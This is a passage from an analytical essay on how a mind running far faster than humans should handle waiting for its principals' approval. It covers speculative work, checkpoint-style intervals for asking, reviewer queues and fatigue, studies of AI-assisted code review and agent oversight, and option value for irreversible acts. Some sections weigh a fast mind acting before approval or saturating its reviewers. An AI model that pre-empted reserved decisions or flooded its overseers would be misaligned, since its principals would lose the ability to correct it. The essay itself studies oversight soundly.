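The mind can also slow to human speed instead of stopping. A one-day wait then feels like one day, and a mind that usually runs 1,000 times faster than a human needs only a thousandth of its usual hardware. It can also follow the principals' discussion and correct a misunderstanding before they vote, which a paused mind can't do. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that longer changes of speed might require moving to different hardware, possibly at substantial cost, so slowing down for a two-minute answer may not be worth it. When consulting a committee, the mind could pause overnight and run at human speed only while the members talk.

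Either way, the mind falls behind its fast colleagues. While it is away for a day, they live through 2.7 years, and they may have finished the project or abandoned it by the time it returns. A mind that works alone doesn't have this problem.

### Doing other work

A mind with other jobs can work on those while it waits for an answer. Suppose again that it runs at 1,000 times human speed and needs a one-day answer before each subjective month of work. Each month of work takes 44 minutes on the clock, so it can do 33 months of other work during one wait. With 34 such jobs in rotation, it never has to be idle. Each job still takes 12.4 days, but it finishes 34 of them in that time, so its total output returns to full speed. At a speedup of a million, it would need almost 33,000 jobs, and the principals would have to answer correspondingly more questions.

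The mind returns to each job after 2.7 subjective years away. After that long, a person would have to relearn half-drawn plans. If relearning took a subjective week for each month of work, the mind would spend nearly a fifth of its time on it. The operators could avoid this by keeping a separate copy of the emulation for each job and pausing that copy whenever its job was blocked. The copies would share the hardware, and they wouldn't forget their work while paused because no subjective time would pass for them.

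Switching tasks makes more sense the faster the mind is. Sandberg considers a worker who tries several tasks before settling on the best one. Each switch takes time, while the gain from a better task grows with the time left to spend on it. A switch that takes a subjective week would use up most of a one-day wait at a speedup of 10, but less than 1% of the same wait at a speedup of 1,000. Sandberg adds that the number of alternatives must stay limited, since otherwise the search takes too long.

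### Carrying on as if the answer were yes

None of this does much to finish the blocked job sooner. For that, the mind has to guess the answer and carry on. Processors have done something similar for decades. They execute instructions before they know whether the program will need them, and undo the work if it doesn't. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents that wait for a slower model, an online service or a person. A quick model guesses the reply, and the agent starts its next step but keeps the result only if the guess was right. In tests that included chess, online shopping and web search, the quick model guessed up to 55% of next steps correctly, and tasks took up to 20% less time. The basic method looks only one step ahead, so even perfect guesses could save at most half the time.

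A fast mind can keep working while it waits, on the assumption that its request will be approved. Suppose it runs at 1,000 times human speed, the answer takes a day, and there is a 90% chance of approval. By the time the reply comes, it will have done 2.7 subjective years of work. There is a 10% chance that it must discard all of that work, so its expected loss is 0.27 years, compared with 2.7 years if it had waited idly. If the hardware would otherwise stand idle and the work can be discarded without harm, carrying on is worthwhile even when approval is unlikely.

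An approval rate of 90% is plausible. In Choi and Joshi's customer-service tasks, simulated customers approved 93 to 96% of the actions proposed to them, although real principals might be stricter about larger decisions.

The expected loss of 0.27 years is larger than it looks, because each question covers only one month of work. On a long project, the mind would throw away more than three years of work for every year it kept. It would still finish much sooner. Assume that a refusal spoils everything done since the question but tells the mind what to do instead. Then only refused questions hold up the project, and with an approval probability p the formula becomes:

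effective speedup = s / (1 + (1 − p)sc)

With 90% approval, the effective speedup rises from 29.5 to about 233. The gain is large because the mind had been idle so much of the time.

By the time the first reply arrives, 33 questions are waiting for answers. If each has an independent 90% chance of approval, the chance that the principals approve all of them is only about 3%, so the mind could also prepare for a refusal. *IdleSpec* (2026) describes AI agents that use waiting time to draft two kinds of plan, one for continuing if the current step succeeds and one for recovering if it fails. A fast mind could do this for its most doubtful questions, but not for every combination of answers, because 33 yes-or-no questions have more than eight billion combinations.

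Working ahead during the wait depends on being able to discard the work. An architect can draw the brick version of a house while the client decides, but demolishing the old house can't be undone if the client refuses. Ye and colleagues limit their method to steps that a system can undo or repair, such as filling an online shopping cart before checkout, and warn against using it to delete records or place orders. *Speculate with Memory* (2026), which describes a similar method, also excludes changes with irreversible side effects.

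When an action can't be undone, a wrong guess risks the harm the action does as well as the mind's own work. If there is a 10% chance of refusal, the expected harm from acting early is a tenth of that harm, while waiting means one day of delay. Acting early is therefore better only if the harm is less bad than ten days of delay. Demolishing the wrong house would presumably fail this test however fast the mind runs. Even when acting early passes the test, the mind has made a decision that its principals had reserved for themselves, and their refusal can no longer change anything. Sandberg adds that people usually have better information later, so a hasty irreversible choice is also made without what they would have learned.

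A careful mind would therefore spend the 2.7 years on drawings, calculations and rehearsals, and wouldn't send, buy or publish anything it couldn't take back. This restriction would hardly affect mathematical work, but a mind that was negotiating would soon run out of things to do.

### What speed is worth paying for?

If the mind does wait idly, its owner may still pay for the hardware. The earlier comparison of costs left out what an earlier result is worth. Let h be the cost of running a mind at human speed for one calendar year, and v the value of finishing a job one year sooner. By Hanson's rule that cost rises in proportion to speed, the mind costs sh per calendar year, and the whole job takes W/s + nL years as before. If the owner reserves the hardware during the waits, the total is:

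total cost = h(W + snL) + v(W/s + nL)

Hanson does not give this formula, but it follows from his rule and the assumption that each day of delay costs the same. As s rises, the hardware bill for waiting, hsnL, goes up, and the cost of delay while the mind works, vW/s, goes down. The total is lowest where these two amounts are equal, which gives:

cheapest speed = √(v / (hc))

If finishing a year sooner is worth 10,000 years of human-speed hardware, and each subjective year of work needs twelve answers that take a calendar day each, the cheapest speed is about 550 times human speed. The table gives the total cost of one subjective year of work, in years of human-speed hardware.

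| Speedup | Hardware reserved during waits | Hardware released during waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,330 | 1,330 |
| 100 | 433 | 430 |
| 550 | 366 | 348 |
| 1,000 | 373 | 340 |
| 10,000 | 660 | 331 |
| 1,000,000 | 33,207 | 330 |

The buyer doesn't need to be precise about the speedup, since a speedup of 1,000 costs only 2% more than one of 550. A speedup of a million costs about 90 times as much. Because of the square root, the cheapest speedup doubles when the job is four times as urgent and halves when there are four times as many questions. A speedup of a million would be cheapest only if finishing a year sooner were worth about 33 billion years of human-speed hardware.

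Even at the speed that minimizes the total loss, the hardware is idle about 95% of the time. But 329 of the 366 units of loss come from getting the result twelve days later, and no choice of speed can reduce that part.

If the owner can release the hardware to other users during the waits, the term hsnL disappears. Running faster then carries no penalty within the range where Hanson's rule holds, though the gain beyond 10,000 is tiny. Actual arrangements would probably fall between the two columns. If keeping a claim on the hardware cost 1% of its full price, the cheapest speed would be ten times higher, about 5,500. Released hardware may also be busy when the answer arrives, and each hour spent waiting for it adds an hour to L.

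### What changes while the mind waits

A mind that keeps thinking while it waits may no longer need the answer when it arrives. A fast architect who asks a committee whether to build in brick or stone might spend part of the next 2.7 subjective years studying the site and find that the ground is too soft for either. The architect can send a correction, but a correction every subjective month would give the committee a new version of the question every 44 minutes. The architect should interrupt the committee only when a discovery is likely to change its decision.

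The mind itself changes too. Sandberg suggests that people, software and organisations have a "change budget", the amount of change they can absorb without losing their identity. The limit applies to how much they change, not how much time passes. A sudden transformation may destroy what others valued in them, while the same transformation might be acceptable to everyone concerned if it were gradual. Faster information processing strains the budget because change accumulates sooner. Sandberg offers no way to measure the budget, so it is hard to tell when a particular mind has changed too much.

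A fast mind can change its opinions gradually over a wait that lasts 2.7 years for it, but the change can seem sudden to its principals, who speak to it on Monday and answer it on Tuesday. They know nothing about the experience it has had in between. Over a job with twelve such waits, it would live through 33 years of waiting and one year of work. If the principals trust it because they know its judgement, they have good reason to prefer that it pause during the waits, since it would then live through only the year of work. If they want an adviser who keeps learning, they may accept the change.

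### Is the wait bad for the mind?

If the mind has experiences and finds waiting tedious, a one-day wait at a speedup of 1,000 could be as bad as one tedious day or as bad as nearly three tedious years. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. On that view, the wait contains nearly three years of tedium.

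Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, doubts that felt time matters in this way. He argues that no known account of felt time makes the claim plausible. On one account, an event feels longer when more conscious thoughts accompany it. But the pace of someone's thoughts relative to outside events does not seem to make a pain worse in itself. On another, experience comes in separate frames, as in a film, and an event feels longer when it has more of them. Mogensen thinks this could matter if closely packed frames filled more of the clock time with pain, but then clock time would still be what counted.

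Many people object that a simulated person could not tell whether the simulation was running fast or slowly, so its speed can't affect how bad an experience is. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his paper, Mogensen replies that two experiences can be indistinguishable in this sense and still differ in badness. Each instant of a steady one-second pain can be matched with an instant of a two-second pain that feels exactly the same, yet the longer pain is surely worse. One reader responded that the numbers from 0 to 1 can also be matched one to one with those from 0 to 2, although the two ranges are plainly different. Another noted that slowing a processor's clock only lengthens the gaps between its steps, and that these gaps seem to matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. For a mind on a digital computer, this is probably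 the harder objection to answer.

*The subject in subjective time* takes the other side, arguing that people's intuitions strongly favour subjective time when it differs substantially from clock time. Here the two differ by a factor of 1,000. If Mogensen is right, the tedium of a one-day wait counts for much less than its subjective length of 2.7 years suggests. The same goes for any pleasure the mind gets during the wait, for instance from work it enjoys.

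Pausing avoids the tedium on either view. Bostrom and Shulman compare a person's survival as an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma, and being paused and resumed seems even more like that. Few people would mind a day of dreamless sleep, provided someone woke them up. A paused mind depends on others to resume it, and it can't remind the principals if they forget its question. BioEdge, a bioethics site, asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time.

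Sandberg has also raised the question of "time-rate rights", according to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* An emulation might have a right to live in real time so that it could interact properly with human society. Hanson objected to such proposals in Overcoming Bias' *Random Rights Are Bad*, arguing that limits on people's options are usually bad for them and that anyone who proposes one should show why it is an exception. This is a good argument against forcing every emulation to run at human speed, but a much weaker one against letting a mind choose to slow down while it waits, or against requiring the operators to wake a paused mind on a fixed date even if nobody has answered its question.

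## How often should the fast mind ask, and how many questions can humans answer?

The running example assumed twelve approvals per subjective year. If the mind could choose when to ask, and wanted only to minimize wasted work, it could use a rule that computer engineers have had since the 1970s.

A long computation can lose everything if the machine fails near the end. Operators therefore save the computation's state from time to time, at *checkpoints*, and after a failure they restart it from the latest one. Frequent saving wastes time, and infrequent saving wastes work. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, wrote that computer centres chose the interval by rules of thumb "with no substantial justification", and he proposed a formula instead:

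best interval = √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)

At one IBM installation, a save took 15 seconds and a job failed about every 14.7 hours, so the best interval between saves was about 21 minutes.

Young's rule for machine time also applies to consultation. Instead of saving its work, the mind asks its principals to review it and waits a subjective time sL for their answer. The equivalent of a failure is a serious error that the mind doesn't notice. Once the principals point it out, the mind has to discard whatever it built on that error. Suppose that an answer takes one calendar day and that the mind makes one serious error per ten subjective years on average. At human speed, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 1 × 3,650), or 85 days. At a speedup of 100, each check takes 100 subjective days, and the best interval is ten times as long, about 2.3 subjective years.

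The best interval balances time spent waiting for answers against work lost to errors, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains. At human speed, a mind that works for 85 days between checks spends a little over 1% of its time waiting. It makes an error once in ten years, on average halfway between two checks, so each error spoils about 43 days of work, which is also a little over 1%. If the mind asked more often, the extra waiting would take more time than it saved.

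Twelve approvals a year is therefore nearly three times as many as this mind needs, even at human speed. Monthly approval would suit a mind that made a serious error about every 15 months. At a speedup of 1,000, it would suit only a mind that made one every six subjective days, which would be too unreliable to employ.

The rule assumes that the principals notice every error at the first check after it happens. If an architect's mistake becomes visible only when the plans are complete, showing the client half-drawn plans more often won't help. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) find in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* that when computer errors take very long to show up, the interval should be at least as long as that delay. The rule also assumes that errors come at random. Young remarked that real failures cluster, because people think they have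 fixed the cause when they haven't. Misunderstandings between a mind and its principals probably cluster for the same reason, so it makes sense to ask again fairly soon after a correction.

### Where the rule breaks down

Young's rule also requires the check to be short compared with the time between errors. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, compared the simple model behind the rule with simulations of computers that took five minutes to save. The model worked well when failures came once a day, became less accurate when they came every six hours, and failed completely when they came every 15 minutes, so that a save took a third of the average time between failures. If humans take a day to answer and the mind makes an error every ten subjective years, waiting for an answer takes a third of the time between errors at a speedup of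 about 1,200.

Daly's formula gives shorter intervals than Young's as checks take longer. When a check takes at least twice the mean time between errors, the best interval is the mean time between errors. For this mind, the best interval is therefore ten subjective years at any speedup above 7,300.

Daly's computers could also fail while they were saving. A mind that pauses during the wait makes no errors then, so it can afford to work a little longer between checks. Neither paper covers this case, but it is easy to work out. Let T be the work between two checks and M the mean time between errors. If everything before the first error survives, a check leaves M(1 − e^(−T/M)) of sound work on average. The mind completes the most sound work per calendar day when

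e^(T/M) = 1 + (T + sL)/M

The table compares the three versions. The last column shows the paused mind's effective speedup, counting only the work kept after the checks.

| Speedup | Subjective wait for one answer | Interval by Young's rule | Interval by Daly's formula | Interval if the mind pauses | Effective speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 day | 85 days | 85 days | 85 days | 0.98 |
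| 10 | 10 days | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months | 9.3 |
| 100 | 3.3 months | 2.3 years | 2.2 years | 2.3 years | 80 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 7.4 years | 5.7 years | 6.6 years | 517 |
| 10,000 | 27 years | 23 years | 10 years | 17 years | 1,840 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,740 years | 234 years | 10 years | 56 years | 3,560 |

The three versions agree up to a speedup of about 100 and then differ. At a speedup of 1,000, a mind that asks at the best interval keeps about half of its speed, although it makes errors and has to redo work. With monthly approvals it kept only 3%, even in a calculation that assumed it never made a mistake.

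Even if the mind asks at the best interval, its effective speedup has a limit. However fast it runs, it does about ten years of sound work, on average, before an error spoils the rest. If it takes a day to learn of the error from the humans, it can complete at most ten years of sound work per calendar day, an effective speedup of 3,650. The limit would double if the humans answered in half a day or if the mind made half as many errors.

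### When saved work is no longer a reason to ask

At a speedup of 3,650, the mind waits ten subjective years for one answer, which is as long as it works on average between serious errors. At a higher speedup, it could redo all ten years of work before the principals replied, then compare the two versions. Two independent attempts at a long calculation seldom contain the same slip, so the comparison would find most slips sooner than the committee could. Above that speed, a mind that cares only about saving work has no reason to ask humans to look for its slips.

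On short jobs, the reason to check disappears at much lower speedups. If a job takes one subjective year and the client will find any serious error on delivery, a single check halfway through saves about nine subjective days of spoiled work on average. If the answer takes a calendar day, the check is worthwhile only at speedups below about nine.

Doing the work twice doesn't help when the mind has misunderstood what its principals want, because both attempts start from the same misunderstanding. An architect who wrongly believes the client wants a hotel will design a hotel both times, and only the client can correct the mistake. On a project of several centuries, even a 27-year wait could save work by catching such an error early, but very few projects are that long.

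For everything else, the reason to ask has to be something other than the mind's own lost time, such as harm to other people. If each day of mistaken work also does as much damage as losing another 99 days of the mind's work, a mistaken day is 100 times as bad as before, and Young's rule makes the interval between questions ten times shorter. At a speedup of 1,000, the mind should then ask about every nine subjective months, though it would spend most of its time waiting. Asking at intervals only limits harm that builds up gradually, so the mind has to ask before any action that would do all its harm at once.

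The mind may also need to ask because the principals have the right to decide, even when it could guess their answer accurately. The number of such questions depends on which decisions the principals have kept for themselves, not on how often the mind would guess wrong.

### How quickly the questions arrive

An interval that is long for the mind can be short for the humans. At a speedup of 1,000, a mind that checks in every 6.6 subjective years works for 2.4 calendar days and then waits one day for an answer. The humans would get a question about twice a week, which most committees could manage if they had to.

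The principals would have more trouble with a mind that asked as often as a conscientious employee. The table assumes that the mind asks one question per subjective week and keeps working while it waits, that each answer takes one hour of a person's time, and that a full-time reviewer (someone who answers on the principals' behalf) works 40 hours a week.

| Speedup | Time between questions | Answering time per calendar week | Full-time reviewers |
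| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 17 hours | 10 hours | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 100 hours | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 1,000 hours | 25 |
| 10,000 | 1 minute | 10,000 hours | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 seconds | 1,000,000 hours | 25,000 |

This is an ordinary amount of supervision for the work done. A manager who gives each employee an hour a week can look after forty people, so a thousand employees also need 25 managers. But the employees do separate jobs, and each manager can get to know forty of them, while the fast mind's questions may all concern a single job. If 25 reviewers share those questions, each sees one in 25 and has to find out what the other 24 reviewers have decided before answering it. This takes time too, so 25 reviewers are probably too few.

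A mind that stops for every answer can't overwhelm anyone, because it has only one question open at a time. Queues come from the methods that keep the mind working while it waits. The mind with 34 jobs in rotation, each needing a monthly approval, produces a question every 44 minutes of clock time. If each answer takes an hour, one person couldn't keep up even without sleeping.

### Why busy reviewers are slow

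Reviewers fall behind well before they run out of hours. Questions arrive unevenly, and when three come in the same hour, the second and third have to wait. The reviewer catches up during quiet periods, but a reviewer who is nearly always busy has few of those. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, questions arrive at random to one reviewer who is always on duty, and some answers take much longer than others. The average time from question to answer is then:

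average time to an answer = working time per answer / (1 − share of time busy)

If an answer takes an hour of work on average, a reviewer who is busy half the time returns it after an average of two hours. A reviewer who is busy 90% of the time takes ten hours, and one who is busy 99% of the time takes a hundred. These figures are calculated, and real offices would differ. If every answer took exactly one hour, the ten hours would fall to five and a half. But wherever work arrives unpredictably, delays grow steeply as reviewers get close to fully busy.

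For a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human, ten hours is more than a subjective year. The reviewer spends only 42 subjective days of that time on the mind's question and the rest on questions that arrived earlier.

If a mind asks one question per subjective week, a speedup of about 150 keeps a round-the-clock reviewer who answers one question an hour 90% busy. At 168 the reviewer has no free time left, and beyond that the queue grows without limit. A mind at 1,000 sends 1,000 questions in the first week and gets 168 answers, so 832 are still waiting when the week ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists a similar problem, oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene", among the possible failures of interacting AI agents.

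Having reviewers idle some of the time is worth the money. If the owner hired nearly twice as many, so that each was busy 50% of the time instead of 90%, the average answer would arrive eight hours sooner. For a mind that runs at 1,000 times human speed and can't continue without the answer, that saves about eleven subjective months of waiting. The hardware reserved for it while it waits costs as much as a thousand minds at human speed, so a second human salary would probably cost less.

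The mind could also save its questions and ask them together. It would then wait less often for fixed delays, such as nights and meeting scheduling, but reviewers would have just as much to read. If a reviewer needs an hour to check each subjective week of work, a subjective year takes 52 hours to check, whether the mind reports it all at once or weekly. One reviewer working around the clock could therefore approve at most 168 subjective weeks of work per calendar week, which limits the effective speedup to 168 times. To go faster, the principals must hire more reviewers or let them read less.

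### What happened when one company's output tripled

Software companies already face this choice with AI-assisted code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed per month. A colleague normally reviews each change before it goes into the product.

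By April 2026 the developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The company responded mostly by asking humans to review a smaller share of the changes. That share fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

Among the changes that people still reviewed, the share on which a reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. This suggests that people's capacity for careful answers hardly grew, although reviewers who approved without comment may still have read the code.

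Careful review also became slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes that got a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from the first line of code to completion. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved in 2026 because more changes bypassed careful review.

Lighter review did no obvious damage. For instance, developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes. He and colleagues caution that such measures miss slow-growing problems, like code that becomes hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic. The main limitation in applying the results to a much faster mind is that output only tripled, and each change still came from a developer working at human pace, whom the reviewer could ask about it. No company has tried a thousandfold increase, but if a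 threefold increase was enough to halve the share of careful reviews, a thousandfold increase would probably leave very little careful review.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. Among those who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 71% said they now concentrated more on high-level matters such as design and intent when reviewing, and 14% disagreed. That would be a good use of scarce time for the humans a fast mind answers to, since the mind can't check intent for itself. However, developers who used AI to help with reviews found it no easier to keep up with the volume. This was a correlation, and the most overloaded people may have turned to AI first.

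The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing. If each question takes an hour to answer and a mind asks one per subjective week, that is just enough time to answer one mind running at six to ten times human speed.

### Can asking more often make things worse?

A tired reviewer catches fewer errors, so extra questions may do harm as well as take time. Turan (2026) modelled this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. A program gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 actions. After that, its reliability fell by two percentage points with each action, until it caught only 20% of dangerous actions.

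In that version, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the program sent every action for review, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. Reviewers with more stamina did better overall, but sending every action was still worse than sending about 70%.

This result comes from a simulation, and Turan says it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Nobody has fitted the rate of tiring to real people, and the simulated reviewer never takes a break. But the assumption is plausible, and it suggests how quickly a fast mind could wear someone out. Suppose the reviewer can answer each question as it comes, and the mind asks one question per subjective week. The 65 questions that would bring this reviewer down to the lowest level would arrive in four and a half days at a speedup of 100, 11 hours at 1,000, and 65 minutes at 10,000.

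Fatigue also undermines the rule for choosing the interval, which assumed that each check catches every error. If a check catches an error only half the time, the error survives on average for one extra interval and spoils three times as much work. The best interval then becomes shorter by a factor of √3, falling from 85 days to 49 at human speed. But asking more often makes reviewers less reliable, which shortens the best interval further. Adjusting the interval can't fix this, so the mind has to send fewer trivial questions or the principals have to provide more reviewers.

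### Do reviewers notice what is wrong?

Even fresh reviewers miss a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve participants, of an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first study, people who already knew such systems supervised three tasks at once. They could read the agent's plan, follow its steps and take over at any time, but ten of the twelve completed attempts to work out the savings from a family's aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer, as did five of ten attempts to collect a set of recipes. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed this, although the cart contained two.

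The third study tested an improved display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to establish the size of any of these effects. Still, the results suggest that a better summary may get a fast mind its answer sooner without making that answer more reliable.

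The participants also often approved wrong answers because the agent's procedure had seemed reasonable. A fast mind could unintentionally make this worse, because its procedure would look very reasonable after 2.7 subjective years of preparation.

Unlike a fast mind, the agent in these studies was slow, and participants complained about the delay. They wanted to do other things while it worked and come back later to review it. One said that it was hard to go back after missing a point. Reviewers of a fast mind would always be in that position, because the mind would have moved on long before they opened its question. If a reviewer took an hour over a question from a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, their understanding of the situation would be six subjective weeks out of date by the time they finished.

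Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the harm to reviewers outlasts a day's fatigue. Their paper reviews earlier research and contains no new experiment. People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention, which they call "approval fatigue". With long use of automation, people also lose the skills they need to judge the work because they no longer do it themselves. This could become a serious problem for a fast mind's principals, since in one calendar year a mind running at 1,000 times human speed could gain centuries of experience in a field while its reviewers slowly lost practice.

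Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. Rotation would suit a fast mind particularly well because it also means someone can answer at night. But if the overseer taking over needs an hour to read the file, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed waits six subjective weeks.

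## Which decisions can wait for a human answer?

If a mind's principals can answer only a few questions carefully, the mind has to choose which ones to send. A reasonable rule is to ask when the expected harm that the answer would avert is greater than the value lost by waiting:

ask if p × H > b × s × L × v

On the left, p is the chance that the answer prevents a harm and H is the size of that harm. On the right, s × L is the subjective wait in days, v is the value of one subjective day of work, and b is the share of the mind's work that has to stop until the answer comes.

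Suppose a subjective day of work is worth $1,000. A mind running 1,000 times faster than humans loses $1 million of work if it stops everything for a day to wait for an answer. It should still ask if the answer has a 1% chance of averting a $200 million loss, since that chance is worth $2 million, but not if the loss is $50 million and the chance is worth only $500,000. If only a tenth of the work has to stop, the wait costs $100,000 and asking is worthwhile in both cases.

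The committee's accuracy matters much more than the cost of its time. Ten members at $1,000 a day cost $10,000, a hundredth of what the mind loses. But if they would notice the problem only half the time, the chance of averting the $200 million loss falls to 0.5%, and asking just breaks even.

Under this rule, a faster mind should ask about fewer things, because the same wait costs more. If asking has a 1% chance of averting the harm and stops all work for a calendar day, the smallest harm worth asking about is $1 million at a speedup of 10, $100 million at 1,000 and $100 billion at a million. The last figure is hard to believe because it assumes that one mind produces $365 billion worth of work a year, and so much extra supply would surely lower the price of that work. If a subjective day were worth only a dollar at that speed, the threshold would be $100 million.

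The rule also leaves out a third choice, dropping the plan. Going ahead with a 1% chance of a $50 million loss costs $500,000 on average, as much as 500 subjective days of work, so the act is worth doing only if it gains more than that. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed that took one such risk every subjective week would take 143 of them in a calendar day. Its work that day would be worth $1 million, and the expected losses would be $71 million. If it has ten such questions, it can send them together and avoid $5 million of expected losses with a single wait that costs $1 million.

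The mind will rarely know p or H to within a factor of ten. It can still roughly judge which side is larger by asking whether the act can be undone, whether the deadline comes from the human and physical world or from another fast process, how much work depends on the answer, and whether the humans would supply information or the right to decide.

### Acts that nobody can undo

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of waiting before an irreversible act. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could either develop or leave wild. People can develop wild land later, but they can't turn it back into wilderness once they have. If they may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now has an extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks, because they can act on what they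 learn. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, which the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the act is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

Suppose a fast mind could flood a valley to make a reservoir. There is a 60% chance that the valley is unimportant and the reservoir brings a net gain of $100 million, and a 40% chance that people value the valley so highly that the reservoir brings a net loss of $100 million. Flooding it would gain $20 million on average, so a mind that had to decide now would go ahead. If its principals know what the valley is worth to them, the mind can ask first and flood only if the answer is favourable, which raises the average gain to $60 million. The answer is worth the extra $40 million because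 it averts a 40% chance of losing $100 million. At a speedup of 1,000, waiting costs $1 million, so the mind should wait even though flooding the valley at once would be profitable on average.

Now suppose someone could drain the reservoir and restore the valley for $10 million. A mistake would then cost only that much. Flooding at once would gain $56 million on average, and asking first would add only $4 million to that. At a speedup of 10,000, where a one-day wait costs $10 million, the mind should ask about the permanent reservoir but not about the drainable one.

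*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two measures of option value. Quasi-option value measures the value of learning while the land stays wild. The other measure, from Dixit and Pindyck's work on investment, is the net value of preservation, which allows for the cost of the delay. For the permanent reservoir at a speedup of 1,000, the quasi-option value is $40 million and the net value is $39 million. A fast mind needs the net value because, at a high enough speedup, the delay can cost more than the learning is worth.

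Irreversibility alone isn't a reason to wait. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that the option value can't exceed the value of the information. If the principals know nothing about the valley that the mind doesn't, and won't learn more by tomorrow, their answer has no option value, even if the reservoir is permanent. Hanemann's result applies to a choice between full development and none, and he notes that some of his conclusions change when partial development is possible. A mind that can flood one small side valley first may learn something without asking anyone, but it would permanently lose that side valley.

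Sandberg's examples of irreversible acts include using up resources that can't be replaced and releasing information. Publishing a method for making a dangerous material takes a moment, and nobody can make the readers forget it. Such acts often follow long preparation. A mind may spend subjective years on the research and need permission only to publish, so it can ask while it still has tests to run.

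### Mistakes that a later answer can correct

For many decisions, it is enough for humans to object afterwards. AI researcher Christiano's post *Low-stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about an AI system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system will make mistakes, but its overseers can correct it before the mistakes add up to anything serious.

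The damage a system can do before a correction reaches it is the number of decisions it makes in that time multiplied by the most harm a single decision can do. That total has to be small compared with everything at stake.

A faster mind makes more decisions before humans can object. Suppose a mind makes one purchase per subjective hour, a bad purchase wastes at most $100, and the humans take a day to object. At human speed, the mind makes 24 purchases in that time and can waste $2,400. At a speedup of 1,000 it can waste $2.4 million, and at a million it can waste $2.4 billion. A type of decision that is low-stakes for a slow mind can therefore be high-stakes for a fast one. To keep the possible waste at $2,400 at a speedup of 1,000, the humans would have to limit each mistake to ten cents. It would be easier to limit the mind's total spending per calendar day, because that limit would work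 at any speed.

Christiano warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety. Even if every big change had to happen in small steps spread over thousands of days, humans might not understand the steps, and things could still go badly wrong. Correcting a decision later works only if humans can recognise the mistake.

Machine learning research gives a rough idea of how much late correction hurts performance. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies programs that must keep making decisions before the results of earlier ones arrive. For example, a program that chooses web advertisements must pick ads for other users before it receives data on whether the first user clicked. The standard measure of such a program is its *regret*, the amount by which its total reward falls short of what the best fixed strategy would have earned.

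A delay adds to the regret in a stable setting, where outcomes keep the same probabilities. The added amount depends mainly on how many results are outstanding at once and hardly grows as the job gets longer. In an adversarial setting, where past outcomes may not help predict future ones, a delay multiplies the regret.

Delay multiplies regret in an adversarial setting because of how the method copes with it. If each result arrives 99 decisions late, the method runs 100 copies of the learning program in turn, so that each copy has its last result before its next decision. But each copy learns from only a hundredth of the experience. Suppose regret without delay grows as the square root of the number of decisions. One program making 10,000 decisions has a regret of 100, while 100 copies making 100 decisions each have a regret of 10 apiece, or 1,000 in total. In a stable setting, the same delay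 would raise the regret only from 100 to about 200. After a million decisions, the regret would be 1,000 without delay, about 1,100 with delay in a stable setting, and 10,000 with delay in an adversarial one. Joulani and colleagues could not say whether a better method exists for adversarial problems in which the program sees only part of each result.

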